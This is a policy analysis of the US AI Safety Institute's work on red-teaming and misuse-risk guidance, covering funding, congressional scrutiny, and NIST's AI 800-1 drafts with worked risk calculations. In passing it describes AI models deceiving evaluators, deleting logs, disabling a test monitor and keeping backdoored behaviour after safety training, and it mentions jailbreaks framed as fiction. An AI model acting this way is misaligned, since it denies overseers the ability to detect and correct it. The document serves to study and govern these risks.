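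Kelly's explanation of what the government could offer companies helps explain this. She pointed to the defence and intelligence agencies for cyber risks, and to Homeland Security, the health department and the Energy Department for biological ones. The institute could ask any of these for help, but it had no such partner for loss of control and would have had to build the expertise itself or find it outside government.

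NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety. Some NIST staff reportedly opposed his appointment. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and had helped invent a widely used method of training models on human feedback, so he knew the problem of losing control of AI systems as well as almost anyone.

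### What the method buys, and at what price

The strongest argument for NIST's approach is that people on opposing sides trust the agency. In December 2024, a month after Trump's election, *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (Basu, 2024) reported that some senators from both parties wanted NIST to keep working on AI. Groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other organisations were pressing Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent, although companies rarely lobby for a government body to inspect their products.

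NIST scientists were working on speech recognition in the 1990s and spent years studying bias in facial recognition before the technology was common. Bill Phillips, a Nobel laureate at the agency, told Basu that its leaders were happy to let scientists explore questions that might not produce results for a long time. That attitude might have made NIST a good place to study deceptive models if the agency had had more time and money.

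Open drafting also has a scientific benefit, because outsiders can find mistakes before the text is final and others can repeat a published test. This depends on the government being willing to publish. In June 2026 the administration stopped the institute's successor, CAISI, from releasing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports of the ban. CAISI can still test models and share its findings with their makers, but other laboratories can no longer check the work.

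This process is slow. The synthetic content report came out almost thirteen months after the order was signed, and AI 800-1 had reached only its second draft when Trump revoked the order, nearly fifteen months after the signing. Kelly knew of the problem and told CSIS that the institute could not issue guidance and "let it sit", but would have to keep revising it. Continual revision suits a fast-moving technology, but it takes up staff time that could go to guidance on new topics.

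A less visible problem is that the drafting procedure can overlook risks that nobody yet knows how to test. Under NIST's framework, organisations should record the risks they cannot measure, but NIST does not have to do the same when it drafts guidance. Each round of comments improves the treatment of subjects already in a document, and no step requires NIST to check which of the dangers in the order it has left out.

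### The strategic vision of May 2024

The institute published its strategic vision on 21 May 2024, a little over two months before the main deadline. The document rests on the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The first principle partly answered people who feared that safety work would slow the industry down. In her slides for the advisory committee, Kelly explained that safety leads to trust, trust to adoption and adoption to innovation. The second principle followed NIST's scientific tradition.

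According to NIST's summary, the gaps the institute wanted to fill included a lack of standard metrics for the most advanced AI, immature testing and validation methods, and poor coordination within and between countries. This list supports working on loss of control, because NIST treats missing metrics as a reason to do research, and few dangers had fewer metrics than a model that deceives its evaluators.

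The three goals are to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support the institutions around it. These are broad, but the plans beneath them are more specific. The institute intended to test advanced models for "potential and emerging risks", write guidelines on evaluating models and reducing risk, and carry out or coordinate technical research. The tests it proposed to run before a model's release included tests for "risks to human oversight or control". None of the order's assignments to NIST had named that danger, so the institute added it on its own initiative.

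This suggests that NIST's staff had neither overlooked loss of control nor thought it outside their remit. It is weaker evidence that they meant to do much about it soon, because including a risk in a strategy takes far less effort than testing for it, which requires people, computing time and a developer willing to provide the model.

Three weeks later, on 11 June, Kelly spoke to NIST's advisory committee, as Tabassi did the same day. Her slides said the institute's testing would have an "initial focus on capabilities that could pose a threat to national security". An AI system that escaped its makers' control could threaten national security, but in Washington the phrase usually suggests weapons, hackers and foreign governments. The slides listed interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, under research. Interpretability might one day show whether a model is concealing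 something, so concealment was still part of the plan, but it had moved from current testing to longer-term research.

### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, before the institute had a director, six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director to question the science the institute might fund. The signers were the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the leaders of two subcommittees, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Representative Foushee's office.

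According to a news report that month, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST staff told the committee's staff on 2 November that the agency planned to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition or a public notice. The report said the plans were then not mentioned at a public session on the institute or at a later briefing for congressional staff. Two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter identified one of the groups as RAND, which had helped to draft the order.

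Besides objecting to the procedure, the members wrote that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy", fail to give evidence for their claims and disagree about basic definitions. They told NIST not to rush the work "at the expense of doing it right", and to hold anyone it funded to the general standards of federal research.

A NIST spokesperson responded that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" for research connected with the institute and had made no decisions. The spokesperson added that NIST keeps its scientific independence in all its work and would carry out the order openly, but would not say whether NIST staff had told the committee of a planned partnership with RAND.

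A reader could easily take the letter as a warning to avoid the topic of loss of control. An unnamed policy specialist at a large technology company encouraged that reading by telling the reporter that people worried about existential risk (human extinction or something close to it) had no benchmarks and did not meet the standards of measurement science. A cautious official might well have concluded that research on deceptive machines would bring trouble from Congress.

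The letter itself is less clear evidence of this. The worrying example in its footnotes was a RAND report on AI and biological weapons that had not been through academic peer review. If the letter had simply frightened NIST away from the subjects it criticised, biology should have been the first subject NIST avoided, but the institute made it one of its main concerns. The letter probably raised the standard of evidence that NIST felt it had to meet, which would have most affected work on the risks with the least evidence.

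Its signatories did not oppose the institute. Two months later three of them, Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, asked for an extra $10 million to establish it, as Representative Stevens's office announced in *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024).

### Money and staff

Congress did provide for $10 million but did not add it to NIST's budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) reports that funding for the agency's research programmes fell from $890 million to $857 million in fiscal year 2024, and that NIST could move up to $10 million of the smaller sum to the institute. The institute therefore got a little over 1% of NIST's research money, at the expense of other NIST research. In the same year, the money Congress sent through that account to local projects it had chosen rose from $62.5 million to more than $222 million.

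The rest of the agency was in no position to help. In *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*, Taylor (2024) reports that the director told a hearing NIST had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and cut back some programmes. The agency also had more than $1 billion of overdue building repairs. Lucas told the hearing that NIST's resources were "spread exceptionally thin" and worried that its new duties would distract it from its core work.

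For fiscal year 2025, the administration requested another $47.7 million for AI at NIST, part of it for the institute's research and testing. A joint letter published by the Federation of American Scientists (2024) urged Congress to grant the full amount. The increase never became part of the institute's regular funding.

Britain's AI Safety Institute started with £100 million (about $126 million), more than ten times the American figure, according to IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*. The gap has since narrowed slightly. Transformer put the American centre's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a two-year $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The British body had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. A bill before the House in mid-2026 would have raised the American centre's funding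 to $20 million, the most that House budget rules then allowed. FedScoop (2026) reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre could use more money.

In February 2025 the institute had "more than two dozen staffers" in Washington and San Francisco, according to a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2025). That month, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) protested a reported plan to dismiss about 500 recently hired NIST employees, including some at the institute.

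The institute's few dozen staff had to test models, write guidance and do research, while negotiating with companies and with similar institutes abroad. Its annual budget was about a tenth of what Anderljung and colleagues had estimated the computing would cost to train one model at the order's threshold. For work on biology and hacking, the institute could borrow specialists whose salaries were paid by other departments, but it would have had to pay for almost all of a team working on loss of control itself.

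## Writing guidance on red-teaming

Section 4.1(a)(ii) of the order required NIST to write guidelines to help AI developers, especially those building dual-use foundation models, carry out red-teaming. Section 3(d) defines AI red-teaming as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. Red teams usually act as adversaries to find harmful or discriminatory outputs, "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", limitations, and risks from misuse.

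The order's definition of red-teaming covers testing whether a chatbot can be made to insult an ethnic group or explain how to make a poison. It also covers a test in which an AI agent is given a tedious job and the tester finds that it has deleted the logs. Nobody in the last case is trying to misuse the agent, so the definition gave NIST room to include loss of control in red-teaming. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that the order's idea of red-teaming seemed broader than the usual one in computer security, and warned against emphasising red-teaming at the expense of other safeguards.

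### Red-teaming and its neighbours

Suppose a company has trained a model to refuse questions about nerve agents. In a capability evaluation, evaluators test a version that does not refuse, to find out how much information about nerve agents the model can provide. A red team tries to get the same information out of the version that does refuse, perhaps by disguising the request as fiction. Instead of prompting the model, penetration testers try to break into the company's network, where they might steal the model's weights.

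A company needs all of these tests because good results on one don't guarantee good results on another. Weak refusals matter little if the model knows nothing useful about nerve agents. But if it knows a lot, someone who steals the weights can train away even reliable refusals.

AI developers often used "red-teaming" to mean several different kinds of test. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) asked NIST to define each kind and distinguish it from the others. Apollo Research sent NIST its own definitions of auditing, evaluation, benchmarking and red-teaming. In AI 800-1, its draft guidance on misuse, NIST puts penetration testing, capability evaluation and the red-teaming of safeguards under different practices.

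### What the advisers wanted

Ee and his co-authors at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wanted developers to ensure that outside testers had enough access, independence, expertise and resources to test models properly. An ordinary commercial interface might reveal too little, so they suggested special research interfaces that would let testers retrain a model or compare it with others in the same family. They also said testers should have the authority to choose their own methods and scope. Because some knowledge of weapons is classified or very specialised, developers might have to work with government agencies or pay experts more.

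Ee and colleagues cited the six months of evaluation that OpenAI's GPT-4 went through before release as a rough guide to the time required. They also recognised a conflict in their advice, since testers who rely on a developer for money and computing power are less independent of it. Public funding was one way to avoid this.

Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, put more weight on timing in *Response to the RFI related to NIST’s assignments under the Executive Order*. They recommended red-teaming at several points in a model's life, by people inside and outside the company. IAPS also wanted safety work to start early, partly because a developer that relies on testing and patching at the end may miss major problems. It cited research in which models trained on poisoned data kept behaving badly even after safety training.

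Both groups raised loss of control. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to write detailed threat models covering at least CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. Their list of actors who might drive a risk included autonomous AI agents alongside terrorists, criminals and states. They thought developers might test, for example, whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources. IAPS recommended that developers prepare incident plans for dangerous capabilities, including risks from "model autonomy".

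NIST therefore had usable language on the subject by February 2024, almost three months before it released its first drafts. However, these two replies did not include a finished test for loss of control that NIST could recommend to everyone.

### The package of 26 July 2024

NIST released two new resources on the order's deadline, along with the final versions of three of its April drafts (Akin Gump, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources*, 2024). The new resources were the first draft of AI 800-1 and Dioptra, a free software package for measuring how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance.

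On its web page about the order, NIST grouped the red-teaming assignment with the ones on benchmarks and test environments, and listed the same outputs for all of them: the AI 800-1 draft, Dioptra, and two testing programmes it had launched that spring. None of these is a manual on red-teaming. Developers could find advice on how to run a red team in one practice of AI 800-1 and a few pages at the back of the generative AI companion.

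### The generative AI profile

The companion, known as AI 600-1 or the generative AI profile, applies NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) to models that produce text, images and other content. It describes twelve risks and suggests actions to manage them. The risks include false statements made with confidence, leaks of private data, bias, environmental damage, copyright infringement, help for hackers, and sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented.

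The list is alphabetical, so CBRN weapons come first. According to NIST, recent studies had found that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered, and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and skill. NIST was more concerned about specialised design tools for chemistry and biology, which might one day help someone design a new harmful agent. It advised developers to plan regular tests of a highly capable model's CBRN and cyber capabilities before building it.

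Loss of control is not among the profile's twelve risks. NIST quoted the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model in a footnote but stopped just before the clause on dangerous tasks, leaving out all three of the order's examples of such tasks. The profile comes closest to the subject in its advice on people who trust AI systems too much and on ensuring that an organisation can deactivate a system when necessary.

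NIST explained that the profile covers risks with an existing base of evidence and excludes "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. Yet the profile's section on CBRN weapons begins with what generative AI may do in the future, and NIST concedes there that some of the capabilities described were beyond existing tools. NIST could reply that researchers had at least run experiments on biological attacks. If so, a danger could qualify because somebody had measured it, even if the results were reassuring. The poisoned-data research that IAPS cited was also experimental evidence, although it studied bad behaviour caused by corrupted training data and could not show how often such behaviour arises on its own.

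The profile's advice on red-teaming appears in an appendix under "structured public feedback", next to focus groups and field trials. NIST described four kinds of team: members of the public, specialists, a mixture of the two, and people working with an AI system that generates some of the attacks. It recommended teams with varied backgrounds, knowledge of the field and an understanding of the society where people will use the system.

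This is sensible advice for finding out whether a chatbot gives bad medical information or demeans some of its users. A large group of ordinary people will try things that a few engineers would not think of. A company that wants to know whether a determined criminal can defeat its safeguards needs more, including a definite goal, a time limit and a way to interpret failure. It would have had to turn to AI 800-1 for these.

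### Practice 4.2, step by step

The institute repeated the order's broad definition of red-teaming in the glossary of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). Practice 4.2 of that document has the much narrower purpose of finding out whether "threat actors" could get past a model's safeguards and misuse its dangerous capabilities. The second draft (2025) calls this practice "Red-team safeguards".

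The reasoning is that if a team at least as capable as the attacker tries to misuse the model and fails, the attacker will probably fail too. Most of the recommendations are about making the comparison between the team and the attacker fair.

A developer first sets the red team a goal. It cannot ask the team to make a real weapon, so it may choose a proxy task, a safe substitute for the harmful one. For instance, it could train the model to refuse questions about a harmless but obscure subject as firmly as it refuses questions about nerve agents, and then challenge the team to extract the answers. In the second draft, the institute added that a proxy must be at least as easy as causing the real harm, because otherwise the team might fail at the proxy while an attacker succeeded in causing the harm. The developer also decides beforehand how to measure success, so that nobody can redefine it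 after seeing the results.

In July 2024 the institute told developers to rely for red-teaming on outside experts who were meaningfully independent and had no incentive to fail. By January 2025 it listed independence as one factor to consider, along with expertise, diversity of perspectives and freedom from conflicting incentives. The change gives small companies more flexibility, and it may help where the few people with the right knowledge already work for developers. It also moves away from what IAPS had asked for and makes it easier for a company to have its own staff test its safeguards.

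The developer then compares the team's skill, money and time with the attacker's. If the team has less of any of these, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access or by breaking a hard task into parts. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker could find out. The institute also suggested legal protection for testers, because their work may well break a company's terms of service.

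Some attackers can only type questions into a model's public interface, while others may hold its weights, so the institute advised developers to find the lowest level of access at which their red team succeeds. If the team fails through the interface but succeeds with the weights, the company has some evidence for offering the model online and a strong reason not to publish the weights. In the second draft, the institute also suggested testing the model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a finished product.

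Finally, the developer records the risk it was testing for, the goal, the team's make-up, resources, access and time, and how far the team got. The first draft also called for a summary of the strategies the team tried and a stated period for which the results would hold, because new ways around safeguards keep becoming public. The second draft omits both, though it does call for developers to consider what may become public and how quickly they could fix a flaw. Without a stated period, results are easier to keep citing after they are out of date.

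### A worked example: 40 hours against 400

The numbers in this example are invented. A company gives a red team 40 hours to get a model to complete a harmless proxy task that its safeguards should block. The team fails. The company is worried about an equally skilled attacker with the same access and 400 hours.

Assume that every hour of work has the same chance of producing a way past the safeguards. The attacker's 400 hours are then like ten attempts of 40 hours each. If the team's chance of success in 40 hours was *p*, the attacker's chance in 400 hours is

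1 − (1 − *p*)^10

| Team's chance of success in 40 hours | Team's chance of failure | Attacker's chance of success in 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 10% |
| 5% | 95% | 40% |
| 10% | 90% | 65% |
| 30% | 70% | 97% |

The team will probably fail in every row, so the company learns little from one failure about which row it is in. The safeguards might stop nine out of ten such attackers, or almost none.

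More testing would help, but the company would need a lot of it. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that the attacker's chance of success is below 10%. If each exercise matched the attacker's full 400 hours, the company would need to see 29 failed attempts in a row, because 0.9^29 is just under 5%. With 40-hour exercises, it would need about 285. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, but teams that know the same tricks will tend to fail together.

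The assumption of a constant hourly chance could be wrong. The table overstates the danger if an attacker runs out of ideas after the first week, and understates it if the attacker learns from each failure and picks up new methods that other people publish.

Practice 4.2 suggests giving the red team an advantage, which takes fewer resources than running hundreds of exercises. For example, if the safeguards consist of refusal training and a separate filter, the company can switch off the filter and see whether the team still fails. For the remaining uncertainty, NIST suggested a "margin of safety", a buffer between the risk a developer measures before release and the risk it expects in the world. One reason the institute gave was that attackers have more time than the red team. It advised a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain, but left the exact size to the developer's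 judgement.

Capability evaluation can sometimes settle the matter with less work. If the model cannot help with the dangerous task even without safeguards, the attacker gains nothing by spending 400 hours getting round them. Success by the red team is also much easier to interpret than failure. If the team had got through in the sixth hour, the company would have known that it could not rely on its safeguards against people of that skill.

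### From unforeseen behaviour to malicious users

The order's definition of red-teaming covered four kinds of finding, and Practice 4.2 focuses on one, misuse. The profile deals with harmful and discriminatory outputs and mentions "adverse behavior" in general terms. Neither document gives developers a procedure for testing whether a model will work against the people supervising it.

The narrowing followed from the scope that the institute chose for AI 800-1. In a note to the first draft, NIST excluded risks to public safety from accidental AI harms. That left the whole document about deliberate misuse, so its red-teaming practice necessarily focused on malicious users. NIST's web page applies the same focus even to the order's example of a model evading human control through deception or obfuscation. It describes this dangerous task as "helping bad actors to carry out malicious activity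 in a deceptive and obfuscated manner", which replaces the risk of a model escaping oversight with the risk of criminals using it.

There was also a practical reason to stop at misuse. Parts of Practice 4.2 would work for loss of control. Testers could put a model in a sealed environment with a dummy monitor, choose which tools it may use and record whether it disables the monitor. But the central comparison, between the red team's resources and the attacker's, no longer works when the model is the adversary. Testers can measure capability by ordering the model to evade the monitor and seeing whether it succeeds. Adding skill or funding to the team helps establish whether a filter will hold, but it does not establish in the same way whether the model would evade the monitor without being told to.

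The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of highly capable AI, acknowledged the focus on malicious actors in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) and noted the need for future guidance on accidents and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) also encouraged the AI Safety Institute to write guidance on risks other than misuse, but attributed their absence to the order's focus on misuse. That explanation is too simple, because the order's definitions include unforeseen behaviour and the evasion of human control. It does show that well-informed people at the time read the order as being mainly about misuse.

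More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, wanted developers to consider how an attacker could exploit products built on the model, as well as the model itself. The second draft similarly suggests testing the model as part of a finished product. The comments improved the test for malicious users, but the draft still excludes accidental harms.

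Drafting was slow, and AI 800-1 was still a draft when Trump revoked the order. As a result, the interim list of subjects for company reports, which included self-replication, arguably applied until the revocation, though nobody seems to have planned this.

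## Writing guidance on misuse risk

The January 2025 draft of AI 800-1 lists 20 practices that developers can use to address misuse, starting before they train a model and continuing after they release it. One is testing safeguards with a red team. The guidelines are voluntary. A developer may replace a practice with one of its own, and NIST suggests that it explain why the substitute works at least as well.

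### What the guidelines cover

NIST limited the second draft of AI 800-1 to the risk that someone deliberately misuses a dual-use foundation model to harm public safety or national security. Its examples are CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse images, and nonconsensual intimate images of real people. Developers following the guidelines would therefore have to consider abuse of individuals, such as faked sexual images of a former partner, as well as terrorism. Some of these harms were already happening and others were hypothetical.

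In a note, NIST also excluded smaller, specialised models from the guidelines, although people can misuse them too. The first draft gave some image generators as an example, so the guidelines covered fake sexual images but not all of the software that makes them. In both drafts, the note also excludes "risks from accidental AI harms to public safety" without giving a reason.

The note does not mention loss of control. But if a model deceives its developer without anyone asking it to, nobody is misusing it, so the guidelines don't cover that case either. The July 2024 list of misuses included "aid deception and obfuscation", which resembles the order's third danger but refers to a bad actor using a model to deceive. NIST dropped the item in January. Both drafts still quote the order's full definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the words on evading human control.

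The main text and the appendices are not quite consistent about accidents. In the appendix on chemical and biological risk, NIST suggested that developers might also consider unintentional harm by researchers who lack safety expertise or oversight.

By the second draft, NIST had another mandate besides the order. A national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 directed the institute to issue guidance on testing and managing risks to "safety, security, and trustworthiness" from dual-use foundation models. The passage NIST quoted from the memorandum, like the order's instruction on guidelines, is not limited to misuse.

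### Before training

The first of the seven objectives is to identify potential misuse risk, and a developer starts on it before there is a model to test. The developer therefore studies proxy models, which are already in use and probably have similar abilities. These are unrelated to the proxy tasks used in red-teaming. The developer collects evidence of how often people misuse the proxy models, how useful they are for harmful work and how well their safeguards work. Less similar models can help too. If a weaker model is already dangerous in some way, the developer should prioritize measuring that danger in the new one.

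The developer next writes threat profiles, each identifying who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that person would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. One ability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a foreign government would use a newly found software flaw differently. The developer keeps the list of profiles on file, with its reasons for considering the list sufficient and a plan for updating it. Some companies were already doing similar work, and NIST's first draft cited the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as references for such a list.

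For each profile, the developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, as in the AI Risk Management Framework. It considers how many people might want to cause the harm, what physical materials they would need and how well society could defend itself. It also records past predictions about proxy models alongside what those models turned out to do.

Objective 2 is to plan how to manage misuse risk. The developer matches each worrying ability with measures to manage it, such as a filter or a limit on who may use the model, and writes down why it thinks those measures will be enough. It also plans the staff, time and research the measures will need, how it will decide about release, and what it will do if later tests show that the measures are inadequate. A company that waits until the model is finished to do this may find, after announcing a release date, that it needs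 a safeguard nobody has built yet.

Objective 3 is to protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary. The developer estimates who might try to steal the weights, including its own employees, and how hard it would be. NIST suggested limiting access to the weights inside the company, or requiring two people to act together. It was unusually firm that a developer relying on secrecy to prevent misuse should build the model only once it has reduced the risk of theft enough, and should adjust or halt development if that risk rises.

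### Before release

To measure misuse risk (Objective 4), the developer tests the model during training, after training and as part of a finished product. It can begin with cheap automated tests. If the model fails at tasks much easier than the dangerous one, that is evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability, and the developer can stop testing. If the model does well or the result is unclear, the developer moves on to more expensive tests.

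The tests should bring out the model's best performance, so evaluators adjust prompts, add software tools or retrain the model. A criminal may put more effort into this than the evaluators did, and the developer has to allow for the difference. The developer also checks whether the test questions were in the training data, since a model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is. The record should be detailed enough for someone else to repeat the test, and it should explain how each task relates to a threat profile. That explanation is often the weakest part of the argument.

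Under Objective 5, the developer adds safeguards in proportion to the risk and estimates the "residual risk" that remains. NIST's examples of safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, blocking suspicious requests, and restricting the riskiest features to trusted users. Developers can also add protection outside the model, for example by helping to improve the screening of DNA orders. If the residual risk is still too high, the developer considers a smaller release or a delay. When it releases the model, it records why it judged the risk to be within its tolerance.

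### After release

Objective 6 is to monitor and respond to misuse. A large service has too many conversations for people to read, so NIST suggested scanning them with inexpensive automated tools and passing the suspicious ones to human reviewers. The developer decides in advance who will handle an incident and may rehearse the response. It also gives employees and the public a way to report problems. It promises outside researchers in writing that it will not sue them or close their accounts if they act in good faith, and it may pay them for each flaw they find.

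Objective 7 is to disclose how the developer manages misuse risk. The developer publishes a transparency report with each major version, giving its test methods, results and safeguards in as much detail as is safe. It shares fuller information, including threat profiles, with other developers and with companies that build on its model, and reports confirmed incidents to databases and other developers. Some details could help an attacker, and NIST accepted that a developer might share those only with national security officials.

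### How much a model adds

NIST applied the guidelines to marginal risk, the misuse risk that a model adds to what people could already do. A model that explains how to pick a common lock gives little extra help to a burglar who can watch a video about it. Without this comparison, a developer could mistake every correct answer on a dangerous topic for a new danger. NIST supported the idea by citing a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues on the societal impact of open foundation models.

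The numbers in the following example are invented. A developer writes a threat profile for small criminal groups, without expert hackers, that want to hold a hospital's records to ransom. A group has to complete five tasks: find a poorly protected hospital, break into its network, spread through the network, lock the records, and collect the money without getting caught. Assume that with existing tools it has an even chance at each task, and that the tasks are independent. Its chance of completing all five is

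0.5^5 ≈ 3.1%

The developer expects the model, without safeguards, to raise the chance of success to 90% for breaking in and for spreading, and to make no difference to the other three tasks. The group's overall chance becomes

0.5^3 × 0.9^2 ≈ 10.1%

The marginal risk is the difference, about 7 percentage points per attempt. Even a model that guaranteed success at both computer tasks would raise the overall chance of success to only 12.5%, because the group would still often fail at the other tasks. NIST made the same general point about public safety harms, which often depend on a chain of tasks, only some of which a model helps with.

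Suppose 200 groups make an attempt each year, and safeguards limit the model's help so that their chance of succeeding at the two computer tasks rises only from 50% to 55%.

| Situation | Chance per attempt | Successful attacks a year | Extra attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools, 200 attempts | 3.1% | 6.3 | none |
| Model without safeguards, 200 attempts | 10.1% | 20.3 | 14.0 |
| Model with safeguards, 200 attempts | 3.8% | 7.6 | 1.3 |
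| Model with safeguards, 300 attempts | 3.8% | 11.3 | 5.1 |

The developer decided beforehand not to release a model likely to cause more than three extra attacks a year. It therefore cannot publish the weights, because criminals could remove the safeguards and the estimate would then be 14 attacks a year. An online release looks acceptable, with an estimate of 1.3. The developer does not fully trust this estimate, so it doubles it to 2.6 as a margin of safety, which is still under the limit.

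If the model makes the crime look easier and another 100 groups try it, as in the last row, there will be about five extra attacks, even though the safeguards work as well as before. The developer would then have reason to add safeguards, restrict who can use the model or delay the release. The number of would-be attackers can matter more than the help each one gets, and tests on the model cannot measure that number.

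The chances at each task are also hard to measure. Suppose the developer gives the model to one group of volunteers, withholds it from another, and has both try a safe version of the break-in. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 90%, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 20 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes more than 1,500 in each. So a developer can discover a large danger with a small trial, but it would struggle to prove that a safeguarded model adds as little as assumed in the third row.

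Marginal risk has another weakness that better measurement would not fix. NIST told developers to count existing models among the tools attackers already have, so each release raises the baseline for the next. A company whose rival has just released a model equally helpful to attackers can truthfully report that its own adds almost no risk. If ten companies each stay within a limit of three extra attacks, their models may together add 30. Developers are supposed to update their estimates when conditions change, but the guidelines do not assign anyone to add up the total.

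### Advice ahead of the science

One reply to the first draft was *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), a letter from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which has nearly 400 member companies. SIIA asked the institute to recognise how limited the methods for measuring misuse risk still were, to provide technical guidance where it existed, and to label practices that lacked it "aspirational". It also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

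This complaint was fair, because a company cannot prove it has followed advice to measure something if nobody knows how to measure it, and its critics can then accuse it of falling short of a government guideline. The institute acknowledged many of the difficulties in the first draft, including the lack of good ways to judge safeguards under real conditions. But it put them in a separate section, which a manager who turned straight to the practices could miss.

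In its second draft, released in January, NIST did not label individual practices as SIIA had asked, but it did describe the approaches in the guidelines as "still nascent". It added that some objectives might be difficult to achieve fully with existing science, in which case the practices would mostly help a developer make progress. It also told developers to allow for immature measurements when judging risk, and added an appendix on ways to measure. Oddly, it changed its description of all seven objectives from "aspirational" to "target".

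NIST added that developers could apply the guidelines according to their size and resources and in proportion to the risk. A small company whose model is clearly weaker than a well-studied one can rely largely on comparing the two.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. It argued that uncertainty often calls for more caution and that evaluations could create a false sense of security. It wanted developers to set quantitative risk thresholds and have third parties review them, adopt "red lines" for development, and be ready to withdraw a dangerous model quickly.

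On most of these points the second draft is weaker than the first.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a threshold for each threat profile | Match safeguards to abilities, considering the organisation's overall risk tolerance |
| Release with too much risk | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
| Last resort during development | Change the plan, or do not develop the model | Change the plan, if necessary by delaying development |
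| Planned responses to new misuse | Restrict access or strengthen safeguards | Strengthen safeguards or add new ones |
| Sharing information about risk management | Include independent people who can disclose failings publicly | Share with other developers and companies, as appropriate |

The loss of the thresholds matters most. In the example above, the developer reaches a decision by comparing its estimate with the limit of three extra attacks. A developer that sets the limit before testing cannot easily raise it when the results are disappointing. Under the second draft, a developer could still set a limit in advance, but it could also wait for the results and then explain why they were tolerable.

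The institute kept some of its firm measures in the second draft. It still advised halting development when the risk of theft is too high, and suggested withdrawing a released model if the danger is extreme enough. MIRI had also asked for a track record of predictions about what models could do. The institute partly met this request by telling developers to compare past risk predictions with what happened.

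NIST did not mention thresholds or cancelled releases in its summary of the changes, and the reason for the softer wording is unclear. Companies may have asked for it. NIST may also have expected a less sympathetic administration and wanted guidelines that could survive it, or thought that precise thresholds made little sense when the measurements behind them were so poor.

### Open models

Several of the practices depend on the developer still controlling its model after release. A company that runs its model online can read suspicious requests, close accounts and repair a broken filter the same day, but one that publishes the weights can do none of this for copies on other people's computers. Under the first draft, an open developer was supposed to consider other ways of monitoring "patterns of malicious behavior" that its model made possible, which would be hard, especially for a small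 developer such as a university laboratory.

In the second draft, NIST dropped that recommendation. It advised developers of open models to set up a way for people to report misuse, and to work with the websites that host models to counter versions designed for misuse. In the table of safeguards, NIST replaced a row on whether to publish the weights at all with one on releasing a model in stages, for instance by offering it online and watching how people use it before making the weights available. NIST kept the warning that a developer has very few options once the weights are out.

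The greater emphasis on marginal risk also helps open developers. If equally capable weights are already on the internet, releasing another set adds little risk, and a developer can make that argument without expensive tests. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, sent the institute detailed comments in September 2024 and later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. NIST announced that it had revised the guidelines to make them useful and proportionate for open developers.

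The change is reasonable for most open models, which are less capable than the best closed ones. An open model at the frontier has no equally capable free alternative, so its marginal risk could be large. Its developer would need to do most of the work under the guidelines before release, because it could not correct its mistakes afterwards.

### Other companies, and other dangers

NIST's July 2024 draft covered everyone other than a model's original developer in a few sentences, but the January 2025 draft gave them their own section, with separate advice for eight groups. Cloud companies can protect the model weights stored on their servers, and app stores can set rules for the products they sell. Companies that adapt a model for their own product should check whether they have weakened its safeguards. Government agencies can contribute what they know from classified work, and members of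 the public can report misuse.

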